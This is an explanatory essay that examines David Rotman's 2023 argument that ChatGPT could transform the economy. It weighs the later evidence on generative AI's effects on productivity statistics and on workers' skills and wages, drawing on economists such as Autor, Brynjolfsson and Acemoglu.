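# David Rotman's "ChatGPT is about to revolutionize the economy": the argument and the evidence since

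## The article and its argument

The science and business journalist David Rotman published the essay *ChatGPT is about to revolutionize the economy* in MIT Technology Review on 25 March 2023. Its headline continues, "We need to decide what that looks like." The essay is about generative AI, software that produces text, images, code or other content on request. Rotman's main example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI had released four months earlier. He thought such software could make people more productive across much of the economy, but he did not think it obvious that most of them would end up better off. He did not want a few technology companies to decide that by default.

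### Rotman before ChatGPT

Rotman is not an economist. He joined MIT Technology Review in January 1998 to cover nanotechnology, edited it from 2005 to 2018 and is now its editor at large, according to the magazine's biography of him. His staff page there lists his interests, starting with chemistry and materials science and ending with economics. When he writes about jobs and wages, he mostly interviews economists and reads their papers, so much of what readers may remember as his argument is theirs.

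Rotman had been writing about the subject for ten years. In the summer of 2013 he published "How Technology Is Destroying Jobs", which the economist Timothy Taylor summarised in a post on his blog Conversable Economist, *Technology and Job Destruction* (2013). Rotman gave most prominence to Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, then both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They believed that technology had been destroying jobs faster than it created them, and that this helped to explain why the median American income had stopped growing while inequality rose. Rob Atkinson, who ran the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, wrote a rebuttal. ITIF's summary of it, *Stop Saying Robots Are Destroying Jobs* (2013), said that technology had never reduced the total number of jobs and never would.

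Atkinson was closer to right about the number of jobs over the next few years. US unemployment fell from above 7% when the two men were arguing to about 3.5% by the end of 2019. But the complaint about incomes and inequality doesn't depend on a shortage of jobs, since everyone can have work and still see little of the gains from new machines. Rotman continued to pursue that complaint, and MIT Technology Review's list of his articles includes a debate he staged in June 2019 on whether to tax robots.

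Rotman returned to the subject at length in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared, in "How to solve AI's inequality problem". He began by asking why growth was sluggish and inequality was getting worse even as digital technology changed how people worked. For an explanation he turned again to Brynjolfsson, by now at Stanford, who had just coined the phrase "Turing Trap" for what happens when human-like AI replaces workers and they lose their bargaining power. On this account, avoiding the trap depends on the choices of the people who invent AI and the people who put it to work. The article contains most of the 2023 argument, but Rotman could not yet point to a product that any office worker could open in a browser.

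### The rush of early 2023

ChatGPT was that product, and more than 100 million people tried it in its first two months. It runs on a large language model, a program that can summarise, translate, predict and generate text because it was trained on billions of words. Such programs sometimes produce falsehoods, as the editors at the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, warned readers of *Exploring the impact of language models on cognitive automation*. In that piece, the economist Anton Korinek discusses the future of work with his colleague David Autor of MIT and two chatbots.

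Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI in January 2023 and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in early February, as Prakash (2023) reported in Fortune. Rotman called this a gold rush and allowed that the beliefs behind it might be as hallucinatory as some chatbot answers. He imagined executives shrieking, "What is our ChatGPT play?" (The line also introduces the 28-minute narrated version of Rotman's essay (2024).) Managers could see a way to make money, but the software's effects on workers and the economy as a whole seemed to him much harder to see.

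The economists who commented that spring were no more certain. Carl Benedikt Frey of Oxford, well known for estimating how many jobs computers might take over, warned that ChatGPT could push wages down. But he told Prakash that the main change was that nearly everyone could use it, and that it was debatable how much of an advance in innovation it was. He hoped for technologies that create new kinds of jobs and new industries. On 15 March, ten days before Rotman's article came out, Korinek, Autor, Susan Athey of Stanford and Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School took part in a Brookings webinar on the question, *ChatGPT and the Future of Work* (2023).

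Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, both of MIT, were much more pessimistic. In a column for Project Syndicate, they predicted that there would be fewer jobs for people who communicate well, and so fewer jobs that pay well, while cleaners and drivers would keep their work. In customer service, for example, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) expected companies to leave chatbots to placate angry callers. They blamed the companies rather than the technology, which they thought businesses could put to better uses.

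### Rotman's own claims and those of his economists

In his MIT Technology Review article, Rotman himself complained that productivity growth had been "dismal" in the United States and most other advanced economies since about 2005. Productivity is roughly the output an economy gets from each hour of work, and its growth is how countries become richer. The slow growth left many people with stagnant wages. What growth there was, he wrote, came largely from a few industries, such as information services, and within the United States from a few cities, among them San Jose, Seattle and Boston. A decade of digital advances had made some investors and entrepreneurs very rich, but most people had not benefited. He therefore asked whether ChatGPT would make inequality worse, or whether it might help, and perhaps give productivity the push it needs.

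The complaint conflates two causes of slow wage growth. Slow productivity growth does hold wages back, but the pay of the typical US worker had also been falling behind productivity since well before 2005. Economists disagree about how far, because the size of the gap depends on how one measures pay and prices. A productivity boom could therefore leave many wages where they were. This is presumably why Rotman hopes for a boom but also asks who would get the proceeds.

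Rotman sketches two outcomes. In the hopeful one, generative AI expands what ordinary workers can do, and the economy grows as a result. In the other, companies use it to eliminate well-paid jobs that had seemed safe from automation, a small elite grows richer, and overall growth barely changes. Rotman thinks the hopeful outcome is within reach, but that much depends on how employers introduce the tools. The headline's "about to revolutionize" is a forecast, whereas the article is mostly about what could happen.

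For the rest he relies on economists, and it matters which of them holds which view:

- **David Autor** provides most of the hope. He saw a chance to "upskill" people, which means to raise what they can do. Experienced workers who had lost office or factory jobs might, with AI's help, pick up the expertise to work in fields such as health care, where employers were short of staff. Rotman sets beside this an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, then graduate students at MIT, in which ChatGPT helped the weakest writers most.
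- **Erik Brynjolfsson** provides a warning and a forecast. The warning is the Turing Trap again: developers who chase human-like abilities will build replacements for people, and wages will fall. The forecast is cheerful, since he also expected businesses to gain enormously from generative AI.
- **Diane Coyle**, of the University of Cambridge, worried that the companies that already dominated the digital economy would dominate language models too. She floated the idea of a publicly funded international laboratory as a counterweight.
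- **Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson**, whose book *Power and Progress* was about to come out, provide the history. New technology has spread prosperity in some periods and not in others, they argue, depending on who had the power to direct it.

Summaries of the article can easily obscure who holds which view. FAUN.dev's *ChatGPT is about to revolutionize the economy*, a digest for software developers, lists the upskilling of less skilled workers, the danger of human-like AI and the prospect of trillions of dollars in American growth within a decade. It omits that the upskilling is Autor's hope, and that both the danger and much of the optimism about growth come from Brynjolfsson.

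All five of these economists think that people can steer a technology, and several of them have worked together or in the same department. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five people who had started from different positions. Rotman's 2013 article provoked scepticism from Atkinson, but the 2023 article includes no comparable sceptic.

### Automation and augmentation

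Much of this debate depends on the difference between automation, in which a machine does a task in place of a person, and augmentation, in which a machine makes a person better at a task or able to do new ones. Suppose an insurance company employs ten clerks, each of whom answers 30 letters of complaint a day. The company would be automating their work if it had a chatbot write and send the replies and kept one clerk for the unusual cases. It would be augmenting their work if it gave the clerks the chatbot to help them find the right clause in a policy and draft replies. They might then begin to settle disputes that they used to pass to the company's lawyer. The software could be the same in both cases.

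Augmentation can eliminate jobs too, although Rotman's two outcomes encourage readers to see automation as bad for workers and augmentation as good for them. In the office example, if the chatbot lets each clerk answer 50 letters a day, six clerks can answer the 300 letters that used to take ten. The other four lose their jobs unless more letters come in or the company finds them other work. Whether augmentation eliminates jobs depends on how much more of the service customers want once it becomes cheaper or better, and nobody can tell that from the software.

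In *Turing Transformation* (2023), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto question whether giving AI researchers different technical goals, as Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu seem to want, would protect jobs or reduce inequality. Part of their reasoning is that a machine that takes over a rare skill can open a line of work to many people who lack that skill. In the insurance office, automating some of the lawyer's work is what lets the clerks do a better job than before, so forbidding the automation would also remove the augmentation.

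### The argument in four steps

Rotman wrote an essay and not a proof, but his case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Generative AI can raise productivity widely.
2. Whether it lifts workers' skills or devalues them depends on how people build it and use it.
3. The few firms that control the technology have incentives of their own.
4. So society should choose deliberately how to use it, and not leave the choice to those firms.

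If the claim about productivity is false, there is less economic gain to share, but the danger to workers remains. Acemoglu and his co-author Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so" automation for machines that are just good enough to replace people but hardly any better or cheaper. Such machines destroy jobs and add little to output, so a disappointing technology could leave workers worse off than a brilliant one would.

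The claim about skills depends on both developers and employers. Developers such as OpenAI build the models, and many thousands of employers decide whether workers such as insurance clerks get a new tool or lose their jobs. Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu mostly blame developers' aims, while Rotman leans towards blaming employers. Ownership of the strongest models by a few firms is a central part of the problem if the models' design mostly determines what happens to workers. It matters less if employers mostly determine this, and the things to examine are then how companies compete for staff and how much bargaining power staff have.

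The argument about incentives requires only a gap between what is profitable for developers and what would be good for everyone else, even if the companies mean no harm. Such a gap is plausible because business customers will often pay for software that cuts their wage bill, while the developer doesn't bear the cost of the lost wages. It isn't guaranteed, though, because developers can also earn money from tools that workers like and ask their employers to buy, and to that extent their interests coincide with the workers'.

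Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion needs two more assumptions, that someone other than the firms can change the course of the technology and that they are likely to choose better than the firms would. Rotman's "we" is broad enough to include managers, ordinary users, governments and publicly funded scientists, who want different things and have very different powers. An employer can choose augmentation immediately by buying one product instead of another, but a government that wants the same result across a whole economy has to work through taxes, research money and labour law, and to act before anybody knows which uses of the software will prove worthwhile.

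## Whether generative AI raises productivity

Rotman hoped that generative AI would end the slump in productivity growth that he dated from about 2005. US productivity has grown faster since 2023 than during the slump. Economists disagree about whether AI contributed much to this, partly because they use two different measures of productivity, and partly because many expect a new technology to take years to affect either one.

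### Two measures

Government statisticians calculate labour productivity, or output per hour, by dividing an index of real output by an index of hours worked. The technical notes to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) list many things besides technology that can affect it, such as investment, management and how hard people work.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain:

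output growth = TFP growth + (capital's share of income × growth of capital) + (labour's share of income × growth of hours)

Suppose that output grows by 3% in a year, the stock of machines and buildings by 3% and hours of work by 1%, and that a third of income goes to the owners of capital and two thirds to workers. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for about 0.7, which leaves 1.3 for total factor productivity (TFP). Labour productivity, or output per hour of work, has grown by 2%. It has grown more than TFP because each worker has more equipment.

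Total factor productivity (TFP) is closer to what most people mean by technical progress, but economists can't observe it directly. They calculate it as the output growth left over after accounting for capital and hours, so any mistake in measuring output, capital or hours ends up in it.

### Why faster workers may not make a faster economy

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, but it faded about ten years later.

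Saving time on one task can add little to a company's productivity. If a clerk in an insurance office spends two of her eight hours drafting letters, and a chatbot halves that, she gains one hour. The company gains only if she spends that hour on something customers will pay for. She also has to check what the chatbot wrote, which Carl Benedikt Frey calls a "verification tax" in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Project Syndicate, 2026; reprinted by Social Europe). He argues that search engines took people to the same information they would have found in a library, whereas a language model can invent a source that looks right. In fields such as law and medicine, where someone is accountable for the result, checking takes expertise and can use up all the time saved.

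Erik Brynjolfsson explains the delay with the "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J. Firms have to reorganise before a general-purpose technology makes them more productive, and reorganising lowers their measured productivity for a while. If the ten insurance clerks spend a tenth of their hours for a year working out a new way to handle complaints, they answer 270 letters a day instead of 300. Statisticians count all their hours but do not count the new procedure as output, so measured productivity drops by 10%. When the clerks later answer 400 letters in the same hours, measured productivity overstates their actual productivity, because statisticians do not count the earlier planning among the inputs.

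The theory fits the history of computers fairly well, but it makes weak productivity figures hard to interpret, because during the dip a technology that will raise productivity in five years looks the same as one that never will.

The statistics may also miss some gains. Statisticians sometimes estimate the output of office work from the labour that goes into it, so measured productivity cannot grow. But this practice is most common in government, and the headline US figure covers only businesses outside farming, so the practice probably hides less than one might think.

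### The 2023 case for a boom

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), dated two days before Rotman's article, estimated how much American work language models could speed up and gave optimists their best-known numbers. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The title is a pun on two meanings of GPT. One is "generative pre-trained transformer", the kind of model behind ChatGPT. The other is "general-purpose technology", economists' term for a technology, such as the steam engine, that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions.

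The researchers had both people and GPT-4 rate the exposure of work in a database of 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. A task counted as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it took without making the result worse. Detailed task descriptions matter because broad ones mislead. Casino cashiers and online merchants both "execute sales or other financial transactions", but the cashier does it in person and the merchant on a computer.

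About 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half. Most of the predicted effect depended on products that did not yet exist. Only 3% of workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to the language models of the time alone, while up to 49% had half or more exposed when the estimate included every tool that companies might build around the models.

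Exposure measures what is technically possible. Eloundou and colleagues did not try to separate tasks in which AI would help a worker from tasks in which it would replace one, and they warned that technical feasibility does not guarantee automation or higher productivity. An employer may find the software too expensive, or the law may require a human signature.

Brynjolfsson and Korinek, who were already part of the debate around Rotman's article, went further in *Machines of mind*, a May 2023 Brookings essay with Martin Baily. One of the three had used ChatGPT to finish a week's research in a morning. They expected millions of professionals to have similar experiences within a few years, and cited early experiments with programmers, writers and call-centre staff (Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023).

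Their estimate has two parts: a one-time rise in output, and faster growth, which they thought was more important. If AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive over a decade or two, and their work makes up 60% of the economy, total output rises by 18% (30% × 60%). Scientists and managers also produce the improvements that raise future productivity, so if AI makes them 20% more effective, productivity growth rises from 2% to 2.4% a year. After ten years, this faster growth makes the economy about 4% larger than it would have been, and the gap continues to widen. In their most optimistic illustration, which combines the 18% rise with an extra percentage point of growth every year, output nearly doubles in 20 years, compared with an increase of about a third without AI.

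The 60% figure is not very controversial, but the 30% is a guess at the average for all cognitive workers, including those whose employers never buy the software and those who get little from it.

### The same formula, ten times apart

In 2024 two groups of economists broke that guess into pieces. Acemoglu published *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied with *AI and Growth*. Both papers multiply four numbers to forecast how much AI will add to TFP over ten years. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an interactive page from a research centre that Acemoglu helps to direct, sets out their assumptions:

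| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP that comes from exposed tasks | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving on them | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value of the work | 53.5% | 57% |
| **Gain in TFP over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** |

Acemoglu starts with the fifth of GDP that AI could affect. He estimates that firms will find it worth using AI for 23% of that, or 4.6% of GDP. A 27% saving on that share would be a gain of about 1.2%, but the saving applies only to labour, which accounts for a little over half of the value of the work. The final gain is therefore 0.66% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel follow the same steps but start with 60% of GDP, which falls to 30%, then 12%, then 6.8%, or 0.68 points a year.

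Aghion and Bunel's inputs are about 3, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07 times Acemoglu's. No single difference is enormous, but all four are more optimistic than his, and multiplied together they make a tenfold difference in the forecast.

Some of Acemoglu's inputs are less certain than his precise figures imply. He took his 20% from *GPTs are GPTs*, whose ratings were based on early 2023 models, which were much less capable than today's. His 23% came from a study of computer vision, which often needs cameras and a custom-built system, whereas a chatbot needs only a subscription. This is a reason to think 23% is too low for office work, but it doesn't show that 50% is right.

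Korinek has since worked with Charles Jones and three other co-authors on a third set of figures, in scenarios that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in 2026. By 2030 AI adds 0.7% to TFP in their "modest" scenario, 3.1% in the "substantial" one and 13.4% in the "extreme" one. In six years, the modest scenario reaches Acemoglu's ten-year total and the extreme one reaches twice Aghion and Bunel's. This wide range accurately reflects economists' uncertainty, but it is of little help to governments making plans.

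The formula also covers only tasks that people already do. It omits new products and the faster research on which Baily and colleagues put most weight, which could make both forecasts too low. Diane Coyle, who worried in Rotman's article about dominant companies, raises an objection that could make them too high. In *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), a post for Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, she complains that almost all such studies examine what AI can supply and few consider what people will want more of. When a technology makes something very cheap, it shrinks as a share of the economy. Electricity generation is now only about 2% of British GDP and printing 0.5%, although the country could hardly function without either. If AI makes routine analysis nearly free, further improvements in it will add little to growth, and most of the economy will consist of whatever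 is still scarce.

### Rotman returns to the question

Rotman returned to the subject in MIT Technology Review in August 2024, with "How to fine-tune AI for prosperity". The article opens with Chad Syverson, a University of Chicago economist, who was checking the official productivity figures with more optimism than he had felt in a long time but did not expect AI's effects to show up in them yet. Rotman still thought that AI could lead to a boom, but he now stressed that getting there would take serious changes of course.

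In December 2025 Rotman discussed AI's economic effects with Richard Waters of the Financial Times in "The State of AI: Welcome to the economic singularity". Waters said AI had transformed programmers' work, but most companies had little to show for their spending on it. He noted that US productivity growth had picked up, but nobody could tell how much of that was due to AI. The premise of Rotman's headline was still open to dispute two and a half years after it appeared.

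### What the American figures show

Two months later Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and that the country was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase". Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, explains his reasoning. New data had lowered the estimate of jobs that American employers added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, but the economy had still grown at a healthy pace, so each worker must have produced more.

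That reasoning is sound, but it does not show that AI is the cause, because anything that lets output grow without hiring would give the same result. Brynjolfsson himself wanted to see several more periods of growth before calling it a trend. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, could not find AI's effect in the data on jobs, productivity or inflation, and was unsure whether there was a J-curve effect.

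The official number was also lower. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth for 2025 at 2.2%, then cut that to 2.1% in a revised release, reproduced in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*. One reason for the gap may be that forecasters in February put GDP growth at a rate of 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025, whereas the revised release gives only 1.5% for business output. Productivity had grown faster in 2024, by 3.0%, when fewer companies were using AI and the models were worse.

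Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle, so the slump that Rotman complained about has lifted, at least for now. But 2.2% is also the average since 1947, and growth remains slower than it was from 1996 to 2004. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) gives 3.3% a year for that period and 2.5% since the start of 2023.

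The choice of starting year matters too, because productivity rose sharply and then fell back during the pandemic. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, thinks most of this swing was illusory, caused by changes in who was working and how intensively firms used their staff and equipment. Productivity fell by 1.5% in 2022, so comparisons starting from that year make the recovery look better than it was.

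Frey reaches the opposite conclusion from Brynjolfsson, using a different series. It comes from the San Francisco branch of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which tries to remove the effect of working people and machines harder. According to its notes to *Total Factor Productivity*, the bank adjusts for workers' effort and the number of hours a week that equipment runs. Frey reports that productivity on this measure grew by only 0.2% over 2025. He calls it labour productivity, but the adjusted series is total factor productivity (TFP), so his 0.2% and Brynjolfsson's 2.7% measure different things and could both be right. Companies may have given their workers a lot of new equipment, which would raise output per hour and leave TFP flat. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, from May 2026, favours roughly that explanation, that workers have better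 tools but the broader gains have yet to come.

The adjusted figure has since got worse, falling by 0.42% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the San Francisco Fed, while unadjusted TFP rose by 1.1%. This counts against the view that AI's productivity gains have begun to appear. It doesn't show that AI has failed, because the J-curve predicts a dip while firms are still investing. The series is also very noisy. Its quarterly growth rate went from plus 2.35% to minus 2.19% within a year, which is too fast to reflect changes in technology.

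In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Philip Luck, who directs the economics programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds that output per hour has grown since 2022 because hours have grown much more slowly while output has grown at about its old pace. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3% a year to about 5%. Luck argues that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover, and have been shedding the surplus since. If he is right, the gain in output per hour will stop when the surplus is gone.

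Luck tested this by industry. If AI were responsible, the industries most exposed to it should have gained most. He tried six measures of exposure, one of them built from about two million conversations with Claude, and none predicted which industries cut back on labour or which became more productive. The amount of surplus labour an industry had held did predict the cutbacks. This is better evidence than any national total because it compares industries with different exposure to AI. The productivity data by industry end in 2024, though, so the test can rule out a large effect by then but not a later one.

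There are other reasons to question Luck's account. Five years is a long time for companies to still be shedding workers they hired or retained because of the pandemic. Hours may also be growing slowly because there are few new workers to hire. Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics told Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) that the labour force is hardly growing. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics sees an effect of AI in information and communication technology, where output rose in the third quarter of 2025 although employment fell. But some of that industry's customers are companies building AI, and selling to them raises output whether or not AI makes anyone else more productive.

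The latest US figures do not settle whether generative AI raises productivity. Output per hour rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The growth rate for the third quarter alone was 3.6%, with output up 3.7% and hours up 0.1%, as Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported. The official estimate for the first quarter, reported by Quartz (2026), was only 0.3%, so the annual figure is a steadier and more useful guide. By that measure, good growth has continued, but a ratio of output to hours cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of new equipment, cautious hiring or a shortage of workers.

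Company executives also seem to be waiting for productivity gains. About 95% of the sentences about AI and productivity in their calls with investors refer to future gains, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity*.

If Acemoglu's forecast is correct, AI's effect will never be visible in the national figures. He expects AI to add 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is less than the 0.2 points by which the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its estimate for 2024 in a single release. Aghion and Bunel forecast 0.68 points a year, which should become visible after some years. Labour productivity has grown about 0.7 points a year faster since 2019 than in the previous cycle, but the match with their forecast is probably a coincidence, because the current cycle began three years before ChatGPT came out and they were forecasting total factor productivity. Industry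 data for 2025 and 2026 would be a fairer test, since they would show whether productivity has begun to grow faster in the industries that use AI most.

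## Whether it raises or erodes workers' skills

In Rotman's article, David Autor hoped that AI would "upskill" people who had lost office or factory jobs, while pessimists expect it to deskill people who still have those jobs. Both words can refer to several changes. In the insurance office, a new clerk may write letters as good as a veteran's, but only while she has the chatbot. A veteran who relies on it may get worse at writing letters herself, and a beginner who starts with it may never learn to write them alone. The veteran could also keep her skill and still earn less, because the company can now hire almost anyone to do her job.

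Most of the early experiments bear only on how well people work while they have the tool.

### Catching up

In January and February 2023, Noy and Zhang ran the writing experiment that Rotman cited, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half of them signed up for ChatGPT, which they could use for the second. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the results from 1 to 7 without knowing who had been offered ChatGPT.

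People without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average to finish the second task. Those with it took about 40% less time, and their work scored 18% higher. With ChatGPT, people who had low grades on the first task improved by one or two points, while people who had high grades kept them and finished faster. The correlation between a person's two grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it, so the first grade predicted the second much less well among people who used it.

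Probably no one's writing skills had improved, though. A third of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first answer unedited, and most of the others changed little. Editing for longer did not lead to better grades, and people who used ChatGPT scored no higher than its raw output. Their grades converged largely because they were handing in the same program's work. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) cites the experiment as a case of workers using their own expertise and judgment to produce the final text, but Noy and Zhang's evidence suggests otherwise. The tasks also suited a chatbot unusually well, since they did not require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company.

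*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) provides better evidence of learning. It followed 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for an American software company. The company gave some of them an assistant built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant suggested replies during each chat. Its developer had trained it on past conversations, marking those handled by the best agents. Agents could ignore the suggestions and followed 38% of them on average.

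Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems an hour, and the least skilled fifth improved by 36%. The most skilled fifth solved no more problems an hour than before. They handled slightly more chats but solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems. New agents who had the assistant from the start solved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate others took eight to ten months to reach. The researchers think the assistant passed on the best agents' habits, which would explain why those agents had little to gain from it.

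Agents who had been using the assistant kept some of their improvement during outages, especially if they had used it for a long time and followed it closely. This suggests that they had learned something. Managers decided who got the assistant and when, so this was not a randomised experiment, but 22 agents whom the company had picked at random for an earlier pilot improved by a similar amount.

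Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, and later evidence supports the pattern only in part. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, found that AI improved how agents dealt with customers but not their success in solving customers' problems. AI also disrupted the best agents' work. Differences between the jobs may explain some of the gap in results, because the software company's chats were long and technical, and a good suggestion could save an agent a lot of searching.

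Weaker workers catch up most easily when the machine's advice is usually right and they can follow it. Autor describes an experiment in which AI did not improve radiologists' diagnoses, although the AI alone was at least as accurate as nearly two thirds of them. The radiologists often overrode the AI when it was confident and deferred to it when it was unsure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a broader review of more than 100 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the best people or the AI alone.

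Better models may make workers' output even more equal, but they may also reduce the need for those workers. If every clerk sends the chatbot's letter unchanged, managers have little reason to keep as many clerks.

### Autor's case for wider access to expert work

Autor hopes AI will do more than help people write letters faster. He defines expertise as the knowledge or competency a task requires, and argues that it pays well only if it is both necessary and scarce. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median guard $33,380. Most controllers could start work as crossing guards immediately, but a guard would need years of training to become a controller.

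He argues that computers widened this sort of gap. They could follow explicit rules cheaply, so they replaced many clerks and production workers whose skill lay in following rules. They also gave doctors, lawyers and managers quicker access to information, which made their judgment more valuable. AI can learn from examples how to handle cases that nobody has reduced to rules, so it could support the judgment of people with less training and let them make some of the decisions now reserved for an expensive elite. This would also make services cheaper for patients and legal clients.

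Autor's example is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with a master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. The number of nurse practitioners in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary was $125,900. He thinks AI could help them take on more of what doctors do, and could similarly help workers in many other fields.

The example shows that people other than doctors can do expert medical work, but software played a small part in making that possible. Nurses and doctors had to create courses and a certification system, and get the law changed despite opposition from the American Medical Association. Electronic records helped them later. Autor acknowledges this, and calls his thesis a claim about what is attainable, not a forecast. He also doubts that AI will let complete novices do dangerous work. An electrician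 can learn a lot from a video about replacing a fuse box, but an amateur who follows the same video may get a shock if his fuse box differs from the one shown.

### What a common skill pays

If AI lets many more people do a job, the job may pay less. Autor agrees, and he and Neil Thompson, also of MIT, have collected some of the best evidence for it. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares two kinds of clerk whose routine work computers took over. Accounting software did the filing and simple arithmetic, leaving accounting clerks the harder problems. Their wages rose by 39%, but their employment fell by 32%. Scanners and stock-control systems took over the hardest part of inventory clerks' work, leaving mostly counting and stacking. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment grew by 175%, because more people could now do the job.

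They found the same pattern across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018. When the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical difference, wages rose by 18% and employment tended to fall. They measured the expertise a task needed by how specialised the words in its description were, so they might have mistaken jargon for skill. Their data also end before generative AI. Still, the results suggest that opening occupations to newcomers, as Autor hopes, would tend to reduce what existing members earn.

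An example with invented numbers shows how much then depends on demand. Ruth and Tom write brochures for local businesses, and each brochure takes four hours. Ruth's score 6 out of 7 and Tom's score 3, so she charges $400 and he charges $200. In a 40-hour week each writes ten, so Ruth earns $4,000 and Tom earns $2,000. Then both start using a chatbot. A brochure now takes either of them two hours and scores 6. Clients no longer have a reason to pay Ruth more, and competition brings the price down to $160 for both.

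If the lower price attracts enough new business to fill their weeks, each writes 20 brochures and earns $3,200, which leaves Tom better off and Ruth worse off. If clients want no more brochures than before, each writes ten and earns $1,600, less than even Tom used to make, although both have half the week free. The chatbot has the same effect on the quality of their work in both cases.

Ruth could keep her higher price if the brochures described medical equipment and only she could spot the chatbot's mistakes. Noy and Zhang similarly argue that programmers' pay could rise if only experts can check the AI's code. If basic knowledge is enough, many more people could do the work, and wages could fall even as productivity rises. They think demand for programming might grow enormously if it became cheaper, but are less sure about demand for advertising. Zhang told MIT News that the right policy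 would depend on whether AI raised the wages of lower-paid workers or of people who already earned a lot.

Autor expects new kinds of work to create new scarce skills. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises a 2026 paper in which he and three co-authors find that new work pays a premium because the skills it needs are scarce. The factories that America built during the Second World War, for example, seem to have helped local people into better-paid jobs that needed more expertise. This is more encouraging for the economy as a whole than for Ruth. Autor and Thompson concede that new expertise usually benefits different people from those whose old expertise has lost its value, and that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers.

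### Skills that fade or never form

The evidence that people lose skills when they use AI is thinner. The best-known study is of endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how well doctors who regularly used AI to help them spot polyps did without it. The software is not generative AI, but it raises the same question about relying on a machine.

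Four Polish centres introduced AI software at the end of 2021 and then randomly assigned examinations to use it or not, according to The Hospitalist. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the software was introduced to 22.4% afterward. HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95% confidence interval for the drop as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the effect could be anywhere from fairly small to alarming. The study covered more than 1,400 examinations by experienced doctors, according to Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*.

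Because the study compared two periods, anything else that changed at the centres could have contributed to the drop. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, which strongly affect how many adenomas there are to find, but they could not rule out other differences in the patients or the doctors' workload. The drop was larger at centres that started with higher detection rates, which the researchers took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable. The same pattern would appear if some of those centres' initial rates had been high by chance.

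By contrast, when the customer-support agents' assistant stopped working, they still did better than they had before they started using it. This may be because an agent who reads a good answer can remember it and use it again, whereas a doctor who waits for a box to appear on the screen may get out of the habit of searching. Neither study tested this explanation.

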